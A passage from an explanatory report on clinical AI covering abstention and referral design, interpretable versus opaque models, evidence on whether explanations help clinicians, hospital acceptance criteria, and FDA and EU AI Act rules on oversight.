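When the system refers a case without showing a prediction, the clinician has nothing to overrule and makes the diagnosis in the usual way. The thyroid specialist, for example, would not have to justify disagreeing with a machine. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the labels the system releases. For referred cases, the hospital needs to make sure the clinician considers every condition the system has not assessed.

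For the longer term, Price proposes evaluating some systems as tools that work without constant supervision by a clinician. That would end the pretence that clinicians check outputs when they have no time to do so. But the abstention layer would have to catch errors that no clinician would see, so it would need to pass much stricter tests.

### Designing the handover

The experiments support some design choices better than others.

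| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Telling people that the model abstained | Tested with clinicians and the public, with mixed results |
| Hiding the model's doubtful prediction | Tested with both, and accuracy was higher with it hidden |
| More explicit wording | Not tested in either experiment |
| Hiding all related predictions when one is doubtful | Not tested in either experiment |
| Asking for the clinician's view first | Used in German breast screening, but not tested separately |
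| Training | Only an exploratory comparison of clinicians with and without experience |
| Regular practice without AI | Proposed, but not tested as a remedy |
| More time for referred cases | Not tested in either experiment |

"Heart failure: not assessed. The software has neither found it nor ruled it out" might be a clearer message than "The model defers to you", which leaves out that the condition is still possible. It would also put the warning beside the decision rather than in instructions that the clinician read earlier. But the hospital should not rely on wording alone, because the clinicians in the experiment had already shown that they understood the deferral message. They also had to rate every condition, including those without a score, so a compulsory box for each condition may not prevent missed treatments either.

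Hiding all of a patient's scores when one is doubtful would avoid showing an incomplete list, but it would also hide useful information. The 28 predictions in the experiment, most of them wrong, concerned 23 patients. The model had made 41 other predictions about the same patients, most of them correct. A hospital would have to withhold all 69 to avoid showing partial lists.

A compromise is to hide the scores until the clinician has recorded an opinion on every condition. The clinician then forms a first impression without the model's influence and can still use its correct predictions afterwards. Similarly, the safety net in German breast screening appears only after the radiologist has called a scan normal. Recording opinions first takes extra time on every case, so a hospital might use this approach only when the model has withheld at least one score. Another option is to explain the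 model's output, but experiments on whether explanations help clinicians have had mixed results.

Training should include practice cases in which the model abstains and the patient turns out to have the condition. Clinicians would learn from experience that a missing score is not a negative result. Missed treatments rose less among clinicians who had used decision-support tools, which makes this worth trying, but the evidence is weak because those clinicians also differed in other ways.

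To preserve skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. They also recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, because a combined figure can understate a loss of skill. At the Polish centres, the detection rate in the second period was about 24% for all colonoscopies, but 22.4% for those done without AI. Switching the AI off may not be enough, since it was already off for almost half of the colonoscopies in that period, and detection fell in those. Practice may also need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

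Staffing plans should use the time clinicians take on referred cases, not their average time across all cases. A hospital can measure this before launch with a small trial. It could give clinicians past cases that the system would refer, half with the planned referral message and half with no mention of AI, in random order. The results would show whether the message makes clinicians miss more disease and how many cases they can handle in an hour.

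## What interpretability adds and what it costs

The safeguards described so far leave the model opaque and control which of its outputs reach a patient. A developer can also build a model that people can read, or add a second method meant to explain an opaque one. People call both "explainable AI", but the arguments for them differ.

A person can read the actual calculation that an interpretable model uses to produce its output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form. For example, a model may be limited to a few variables, or required to predict risk that only rises with age. Rudin treats interpretability as a matter of degree, from a rule that people can understand as a whole to a large model with one or two such constraints.

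With a post hoc explanation, the opaque model still makes the prediction. Rudin objects that the explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

An explanation can match every output of a model and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose an opaque model predicts kidney failure from age and a blood test. A second model, built to explain the first, might reproduce nearly all its predictions by using nursing home residence instead of age, since most residents are old. A doctor told that living in a nursing home raised the patient's predicted risk would misunderstand how the opaque model made its prediction.

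For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the output. Rudin gives an example in which a network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost the same. On a chest X-ray, a map may highlight a shadow in the left lung without showing whether the network classified it as pneumonia, fluid or a tumour. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque models but also doubt explanations, because the explaining method is itself a complicated program that a doctor needs some reason to believe.

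### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a third, less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

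Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that took the model's prediction of low risk as a sign of mild illness would have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with low risk. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing, so they abandoned the networks. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

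Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each f is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a small map for a pair of variables. The pneumonia model had 46 variables and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect it as 56 graphs. The graph for age runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 or more. That difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by exp(0.6), or about 1.8, if everything else is equal.

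The new model learned the asthma pattern too. Its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Another graph showed a lower risk when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. Anyone who suspects a graph is misleading can delete or redraw it without changing the others.

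### Why an abstention layer would miss the problem

Suppose the past records include 200 pneumonia patients with asthma. All of them received intensive care and 10 died, but 50 would have died at home. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk of death is perfectly calibrated on these records. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, it will expect 10 deaths among 200 similar patients, but 50 will die.

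None of the checks in an abstention layer would stop this. The records are complete, so the patients pass the quality check. The training data contain many similar patients, so they pass the distance check too. Five networks trained on the same records would make similar predictions. A conformal method would produce the set "survives", which is correct for 95% of the asthma patients in the calibration data because those patients also had intensive care.

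A retrospective test would also miss this problem, because it would count 190 of the 200 low-risk predictions as correct. Learning to defer could make matters worse. A clinician who had judged these patients to be in danger would appear wrong about most of them, so the system would learn not to refer such cases to clinicians.

The records show how often patients died with the care they received, while the hospital wants to know how often they would die without it. An abstention layer tests whether the model is likely to be right about deaths with that care, because that is what it was trained to predict. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use, for instance by a health insurer, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. This distinction also weakens the pneumonia case as an argument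 against opacity, because developers of any type of model could have foreseen the danger by asking how treatment affected the recorded deaths.

However, the researchers noticed the danger only when they read the rule. Reading it put no patients at risk, whereas a trial that sent asthma patients home might have revealed the problem through their deaths. This is why it is useful in practice to count interpretability as inherently safe design, as Varshney does.

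Inspecting a model has limits too. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors already believed, but a misleading pattern that fits their expectations would be much harder to spot. Correcting the model also requires judgement, because deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as harmless, and someone would have to estimate any positive value used in its place.

The project's researchers exposed the problem with a different model from the one they had hoped to use. A hospital can do the same by training a readable model on the records used to train an opaque product and checking it for suspicious rules. This would catch patterns that both models learn, but not those that only the opaque model is flexible enough to learn.

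### The accuracy gap

Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, a readable model need not be less accurate when the data are structured, that is, arranged in a table with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, it found faults in the data and in its own assumptions, and correcting them improved performance more than changing the method did.

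The two medical datasets that Caruana and colleagues used support her. These are the AUCs for predicting death from pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
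| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Logistic regression had the lowest AUC on both tasks, but the additive model with pairs did as well as the opaque models or slightly better. The apparent loss in performance from using a readable model therefore depends heavily on which readable model a developer tries. Comparing a deep network with the simplest available rule will usually overstate that loss.

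More recently, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The datasets come from many fields, so the result is a good reason for a hospital to try an additive model, but it can't be used to predict how much the models' accuracy would differ on that hospital's own records.

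Two things could make the gap look smaller than it is. The readmission data have thousands of variables, and a doctor can read any single graph in such a model, but nobody is likely to read them all. Models with similar AUCs can also differ in ways that matter for abstention. In the comparison of mammography products, the one with the lower AUC could clear more women at the strictest safety level. A fair comparison would fix the acceptable rate of missed disease and measure how many patients each model can classify at that rate.

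Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into the network. One design compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the weighted similarities. A doctor can then see which earlier images led to the diagnosis. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites several studies that added constraints of this kind without a significant loss of accuracy.

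These networks are only partly readable. A doctor can see that a patch of skin resembles a patch from an earlier melanoma, but nobody can follow the calculations the network uses to measure the resemblance, and it might be responding to the lighting. Some interpretability constraints also reduce accuracy. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) simplified an opaque model of breast cancer risk so that its predictions came from differences between the left and right breasts, and its AUC was roughly 0.05 lower. Requiring a model that a person can follow all the way from pixels to diagnosis would probably reduce accuracy much more.

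### How understanding affects results

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can be better for patients if clinicians understand it. A diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it, and clinicians don't always follow a model that outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Hatherley and colleagues report that this aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the system make a mistake and people who find the system opaque.

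Suppose doctors working alone are right for 80% of patients, an opaque model is right for 92%, and an interpretable model is right for 90%. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque model 60% of the time and the interpretable one 90% of the time. If their decisions to follow a model don't depend on whether it is right, they will be right for about 87% of patients with the opaque model (0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 80%) and 89% with the interpretable one (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80%).

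A readable model also makes it easier for doctors to use information that the model lacks. If a doctor knows that a patient's mother and sister both had breast cancer, she can check whether a points-based score already includes family history. With an opaque model, she may count it twice or not at all. Rudin adds that data-entry mistakes are more likely when a tool has many inputs. If staff fill in 130 items by hand, with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

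Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, worry that opaque models can hinder the doctor's conversation with the patient. A model might recommend the chemotherapy that prolongs life the most, although the patient would prefer fewer side effects. If neither doctor nor patient can see that the recommendation puts longer life ahead of fewer side effects, they can't properly discuss that choice. This objection is strongest when a model recommends treatment and weaker when it only reports whether a retina is damaged.

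The argument about results depends on how clinicians behave, and its weakness is that their behavior varies. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 clinicians to diagnose sore throats from written cases and photographs. For the first four cases, the clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a readable rule based on the patient's age and a few signs and symptoms. For the next four, they had a simulated AI system's predictions with some supporting information. They trusted the AI less than the score and asked for more confirmatory tests when using the AI, but they agreed with it more often and diagnosed more accurately.

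The clinicians preferred the readable rule, as Hatherley and colleagues would expect, but they still did better with the AI. The experiment can't settle the matter, because the AI was always right, the clinicians were probably already familiar with the score, and they always saw the cases with the score first. It also doesn't apply to systems such as IDx-DR, which give a result without a clinician's interpretation. For those systems, the accuracy of the model and its checks matters more than whether a doctor understands the model.

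### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Hatherley and colleagues describe, and oppose, the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. London holds that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients offsets the loss of accuracy.

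Choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one can mean missing more cases. If 500 people in a screening programme have a disease, an opaque model that detects 90% of them finds 450. A readable model that detects 86% finds 430, leaving 20 more people undiagnosed. A convincing explanation can also do harm when it replaces testing. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

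*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many models change as they receive new information. Even a fixed model can perform differently when the patients or the scanner change. A drug trial therefore remains informative for longer than a test of a model. The comparison also sets a high standard. Aspirin and lithium are accepted because there is evidence that they benefit patients, and a model that has only classified past records correctly lacks such evidence.

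Hatherley and colleagues accept London's argument against an outright ban on opaque models. They reply that it does not settle which model to choose when a readable one is available, and that measured accuracy does not guarantee better health. London's condition about offsetting benefits allows for this reply, so the two sides disagree less about principle than about how often readability helps patients.

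### Reliability as grounds for trust

Durán and Jongsma give the case for using opaque models a more general basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor may believe a model's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, which means comparing results with known solutions and with real data. The others are tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a record of successful and unsuccessful use, and the judgement of experts.

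A model's reliability justifies believing its results, but not necessarily acting on them. Suppose a model correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor starts antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first, and even with an interpretable model they would still have to decide whether to treat now or wait.

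The pneumonia case is a difficult test for this view. The neural networks would have passed validation against past records, and the asthma pattern would probably have survived changes to the model because it was real. The networks had no record of use. That leaves expert judgement, and the experts saw the problem only after they could read the pattern in another model. Durán and Jongsma do say that methods for revealing a model's inner workings can contribute to the evidence of reliability. Véliz and colleagues note some confusion in the paper, which says in one place that trust doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary.

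Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable model can become unreliable when circumstances change. They imagine a model that has learned to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan is doubtful and the patient lives near a toxic factory. This rule is sound while the factory is open. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model's diagnoses may still lead to unnecessary surgery for people from that area. The error is hard to notice because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have been harmless.

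In an additive model, the postcode would have its own graph, and staff who heard that the factory had closed could delete that graph. With an opaque model, the hospital would have to detect the change from its results. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials could reveal this kind of overtreatment, but that standard is hard to meet when a system's patients keep changing.

### What an explanation can vouch for

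In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods of post hoc explanation are unlikely to provide what people want from them when a clinician is deciding about one patient. A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy may therefore be unable to make up for its opacity with explanations. This criticism by itself supports neither side of the wider dispute. Rudin makes much the same criticism and concludes that developers should build readable models, but someone who shares London's view can accept it and conclude that hospitals should rely on testing.

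Explanations can be useful to people who examine the model as a whole. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. Researchers who examined how it worked found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction might be accurate, but it would fail if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits. An auditor who examines hundreds of predictions can find a pattern like this even if some of the explanations are wrong, but a doctor who sees one explanation for one patient has no others to compare it with.

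This reply doesn't really contradict Ghassemi and colleagues. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The remaining dispute is about what to show the clinician, which experiments can test.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The most direct test is a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), by the team that later examined withheld predictions. The team recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused patients' respiratory failure, the same task as in the later study. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to predict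 pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays, which should have helped them recognise the bias.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have made no difference or undone more than half of the harm. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done better without the biased model, so a hospital can't rely on such heat maps to protect patients from it.

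Later studies have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain after adding the heat map is about 7 readings out of 875 and is not statistically significant. It could also come from looking at the scan again, because the neurosurgeons saw the heat map last.

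Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Participants understood counterfactual explanations best, trusted them most and were most satisfied with them. These explanations show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust does not help when the model is wrong.

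The strep throat experiment found better diagnoses with AI, but it can't show that the explanations were responsible. All three groups received some kind of supporting information, so no group saw the prediction alone. The AI was also never wrong, so participants had none of its errors to catch.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) studied how 19 intensive-care doctors responded to safe and unsafe recommendations from an AI system. The doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis and received explanations together with the recommendations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not at the explanations that came with them. The study was small, but it suggests that explanations may fail to expose errors partly because doctors who notice something wrong don't turn to the explanation to find out what it is.

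Researchers can also test whether clinicians notice a bad explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) shuffled the reasons given for recommended insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without a warning. The test covered only 10 cases, too few to estimate how often a false explanation would deceive a clinician.

All these experiments used post hoc or simulated explanations, so they are poor evidence against interpretable models. A doctor can look at the graph for asthma and recognise that what the model has learned about patients is false, whereas a heat map only marks a place on an image. Researchers would have to give some clinicians an interpretable model and others an opaque one, with the same errors planted in both, to find out whether that helps in practice.

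## Deciding whether to accept a less interpretable model

The evidence doesn't support a general rule for or against opaque models, so a hospital has to ask how much a particular model would help its patients, and whether the checks, staff and monitoring around the model would protect them when it is wrong.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
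| Does the opaque model beat the best interpretable one on outcomes that matter? | Missed disease and unnecessary treatment for both models on the same patients | Reject the opaque model |
| Does the gain survive when both models refer the same share of patients? | All errors, including clinicians' errors on referred cases | Reject the opaque model |
| Are its confident errors rare and detectable? | A review of every wrong label it releases, plus tests on unlisted diseases and on each patient group | Don't release labels without a clinician |
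| Can a clinician take the referred cases in time? | Expected referrals per week, and the time each one takes | Reject any system that depends on referral |
| Can staff reverse the harm? | How soon someone would discover an error, and whether treatment would still work | Require a clinician's approval before anyone acts |
| Can the hospital monitor the system and switch it off? | Audits at each site and a rehearsed shutdown | Reject the opaque model |

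The hospital should treat a missing answer as a no. Patients may then go without a better model while the hospital collects evidence. The hospital can reduce this delay by running the model on live cases without showing anyone its output, as Google did with its mammography model.

### Outcomes that matter

A hospital doesn't know whether it needs an opaque model until someone compares that model with a good interpretable one, such as an additive model for tabular records. The hospital can ask the opaque product's manufacturer for this comparison, or train an additive model on its own past records and compare the two itself.

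The model with fewer total errors can also be the more harmful one. Suppose an opaque model makes 160 errors, 30 of them missed cancers, and an interpretable model makes 240 errors, 20 of them missed cancers. All the other errors are false alarms. If one missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, the opaque model's errors are as harmful as 1,630 false alarms (30 × 50 + 130) and the interpretable model's are as harmful as 1,220 (20 × 50 + 220).

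### Comparing models at the same referral rate

A model that refers more patients will usually look more accurate on the rest. To compare two models fairly, testers should set the thresholds so that both refer the same share of patients, then count the errors across all patients, including those referred.

Suppose both models assess the same 10,000 patients and each refers 2,000 of them to clinicians. The two referred groups may differ, but clinicians make 100 errors in each, and the two models' own errors are equally serious on average.

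| | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' errors on 2,000 referred patients | 100 | 100 |
| Model's errors on 8,000 kept patients | 240 (3%) | 160 (2%) |
| Total errors | 340 | 260 |

The opaque model has a gain of 80. In practice, one model may refer harder cases than the other, so the clinicians' errors might differ between the two arrangements. The comparison therefore has to include those errors.

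The hospital might also get the same gain by referring more patients. Suppose the interpretable model makes 120 of its 240 errors on the 800 kept patients for whom its confidence is lowest. If clinicians took these patients too and made errors on 5% of them, as they do on the other referrals, they would make 40 errors instead of 120. The total with the interpretable model would fall to 260, the same as with the opaque model, but clinicians would have 2,800 referrals instead of 2,000. A hospital with enough staff might prefer that to an opaque model.

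If the two models' errors are unrelated, the 95% range for the difference of 80 errors runs from about 41 to 119. A small test can't establish a gain of this size. For example, a test on 1,000 patients might find 24 errors on the kept cases with the interpretable model and 16 with the opaque one. The 95% range would then run from 4 more errors with the opaque model to 20 fewer.

### When one site goes wrong

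Now suppose that 800 of the 8,000 kept patients come from one site, which installs a new scanner. The opaque model's error rate there rises from 2% to 15%, and nobody notices. It makes 120 errors at that site instead of 16, which raises its total from 260 to 364. It had been making 80 fewer errors than the interpretable model, and now it makes 24 more.

Each site needs its own audit, because the fault would be hard to detect from the overall error rate, which rises only from 2% to 3.3%. Suppose auditors check 60 kept cases and investigate if they find at least five errors. If they draw the cases at random from all the sites, they have about a 5% chance of investigating. If they draw them all from the affected site, the chance is about 96%, compared with less than 1% at a site with no fault.

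The audit also has to be quick. If it reveals the fault after 200 of the 800 patients, the opaque model will have made only 26 extra errors. The site could then use the interpretable model for the other 600, which would add 6 errors compared with a working opaque model. The net gain across all the patients would still be 48 avoided errors.

All this assumes that the new scanner does not affect the interpretable model. If that model's error rate at the site also rose to 15%, the opaque model would still make 72 fewer errors. Opacity is a disadvantage here only if the opaque model fails more often, or if staff take longer to find and correct its faults. The second is plausible, since staff can search an interpretable model for the term that the new scanner has disrupted, though they would still need an audit to discover that something was wrong.

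### Confident errors and lasting harm

The opaque model's original 160 errors on kept patients all got past the abstention layer. Testers should review them individually and ask whether any practical check would have caught them. If many come from portable scanners, for example, the hospital can refer all portable-scanner images. If the errors look just like the model's correct answers, no check on the input or the confidence will separate the two, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept the errors.

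Whether to accept a less interpretable model depends partly on whether staff can reverse the harm from its errors. To do so, they have to discover the error while treatment can still work. If a model misses mild eye disease, staff may be able to find and treat it when the patient returns for screening the next year. If a model's error leads to unnecessary cancer surgery, staff may never discover the error, and treatment may not be able to undo the harm.

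*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician to approve from placing an order without approval. It argues that human oversight is most useful before a serious or irreversible action, and less useful as a nominal review at the end. A hospital can therefore still consider an opaque model when its mistakes could cause irreversible harm, but only if a clinician approves its actions first. If no clinician is available to do this, the hospital should reject the model.

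### Time to see the referred patients

In the example, 2,000 referrals over 50 weeks is 40 a week. If the clinicians can see only 30, the queue grows by 10 patients a week, and after six months 260 people are waiting, which is nearly nine weeks' work. The table's figure of 100 errors depends on clinicians seeing patients in time to help them, so the comparison is no longer valid with this delay.

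Lowering the referral rate to match the number of available clinicians would shorten the queue, but the models would then handle cases where their predictions are less certain. The hospital would have to repeat the comparison at the new rate. An interpretable model also needs enough clinicians, because interpretability doesn't shorten the wait for referred patients.

### Screening images with a prompt second reader

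A clinic that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy might have an opaque model read the photographs first, then have a specialist read every referred photograph before the patient goes home.

The opaque model is probably more accurate than a fully readable one, since fully readable models perform poorly on raw pixels. The clinic should still ask for a comparison with a partly readable network at the same referral rate. Testers can find confident errors by comparing the released labels with specialists' grades from better photographs. The result should also include a note that the system checked only for retinopathy.

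When a specialist reads referred photographs promptly, a referral causes little delay, so the clinic can set cautious thresholds. If the model misses mild retinopathy, there will often be another chance to detect it at the next screening round, as long as the patient returns. Severe disease can't wait that long, which is a reason to set the rule-out threshold particularly low. The specialist can also read a random sample of the cleared photographs each week.

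Shutting down the model is the weak point, because a specialist who has time to read a fifth of the photographs can't suddenly read all of them. The clinic needs a tested fallback, such as a remote reading service that returns results more slowly. If it has one and the comparison shows a gain, the clinic has good reason to accept the opaque model.

### Recommending treatment when nobody is free to check

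Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a very different system called AI Clinician, a research project at Imperial College London. It uses 48 items from the electronic record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in each four-hour period. Its developers meant it to advise a clinician, who would make the final decision. Suppose a hospital instead let a system like this set doses overnight on a ward where nobody had time to check them.

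Evidence of a gain would be hard to find. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the developers had evaluated AI Clinician only on past records, without anyone following its advice. Such records can mislead, as the pneumonia records did about asthma.

Confident errors would also be hard to catch. Habli and colleagues point out that electronic records can't capture some of the fluid a patient loses, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone a clinician could see is already waterlogged. That patient's record could be complete and typical, in which case an abstention layer would release the recommendation. The system also doesn't use the patient's earlier states when it makes a decision, so it might suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose that a clinician would avoid.

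If the system abstained, nobody would be there to take the case. A wrong dose could do serious harm before morning. Monitoring would be slow to detect extra deaths, because about 20% of these patients die within 90 days anyway. If the system raised that rate to 22%, the hospital would need results from about 3,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

These answers rule out unattended use of the opaque model and of a readable one, which would have no more information about the patient with fluid overload. The ward should keep to its standard care overnight. If a doctor later has a few minutes to review each recommendation, the readable model becomes the better choice, because she can see which measurements led to the dose and compare them with the patient's condition.

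### US rules on decision-support software

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it as one. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as test results in a patient's record. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Under Criterion 4, it must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

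To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their patients. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values, much as an abstention layer does when it gives a reason for a referral. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

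This list doesn't rule out machine learning, and the FDA accepts a general description of the method. But one of its examples shows where opaque software is likely to fail. The program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the clinician can't tell exactly which information it used, how independent the validation data were or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A points-based score shows those variables automatically, whereas a post hoc explanation may list the wrong ones.

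Software that fails a criterion can still reach the market as a device, as IDx-DR did. A hospital should ask the acceptance questions even about software that meets all four, because it has not passed an FDA review and a readable model can still be wrong.

Urgency matters as much as readability. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Automation bias also increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm such as COMPOSER's therefore counts as a device however readable the model is. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has left the meaning of "time critical" unclear. The guidance gives some hints, though. Software that predicts future heart problems from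 blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can fall outside the FDA's active oversight, but a version that predicts them within the next 24 hours can't.

Both systems in the applied tasks would be devices even if they were readable, because the retinal model analyses images and the sepsis system gives specific doses for urgent treatment. Criterion 4 makes the most difference for slower decisions based on written records, such as choosing among treatments for depression.

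### EU rules on transparency and oversight

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under the EU's device rules. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger patients. The European Commission's page on the human oversight provision, *Article 14*, explains that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that the people overseeing a system must stay aware of automation bias and be able to stop the system or override its decision.

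Neither article requires a model whose calculations a person can follow. An opaque model could comply if staff understood what its output meant, knew where it was unreliable and had the power to overrule it. A forced classifier that reports "low risk" without indicating that half the record is missing would have more trouble complying. Abstention helps with both articles because it shows staff when not to use the output and leaves the case for them to decide. It doesn't provide oversight of the labels the system does release.

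These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the device rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. A separate proposal would go further and make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

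A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit before the 2028 date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a system in 2029 could therefore receive one that was not designed to meet Article 14. The hospital should ask when the product first went on sale and write the oversight it needs into the contract.

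Compliance with Article 14 will also be hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance methods can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. For example, it is easier to confirm that a stop button works than that a tired doctor will press it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A hospital can fill part of this gap by testing how its staff respond to referred cases and to wrong labels.

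### Requirements that rise with delegated authority

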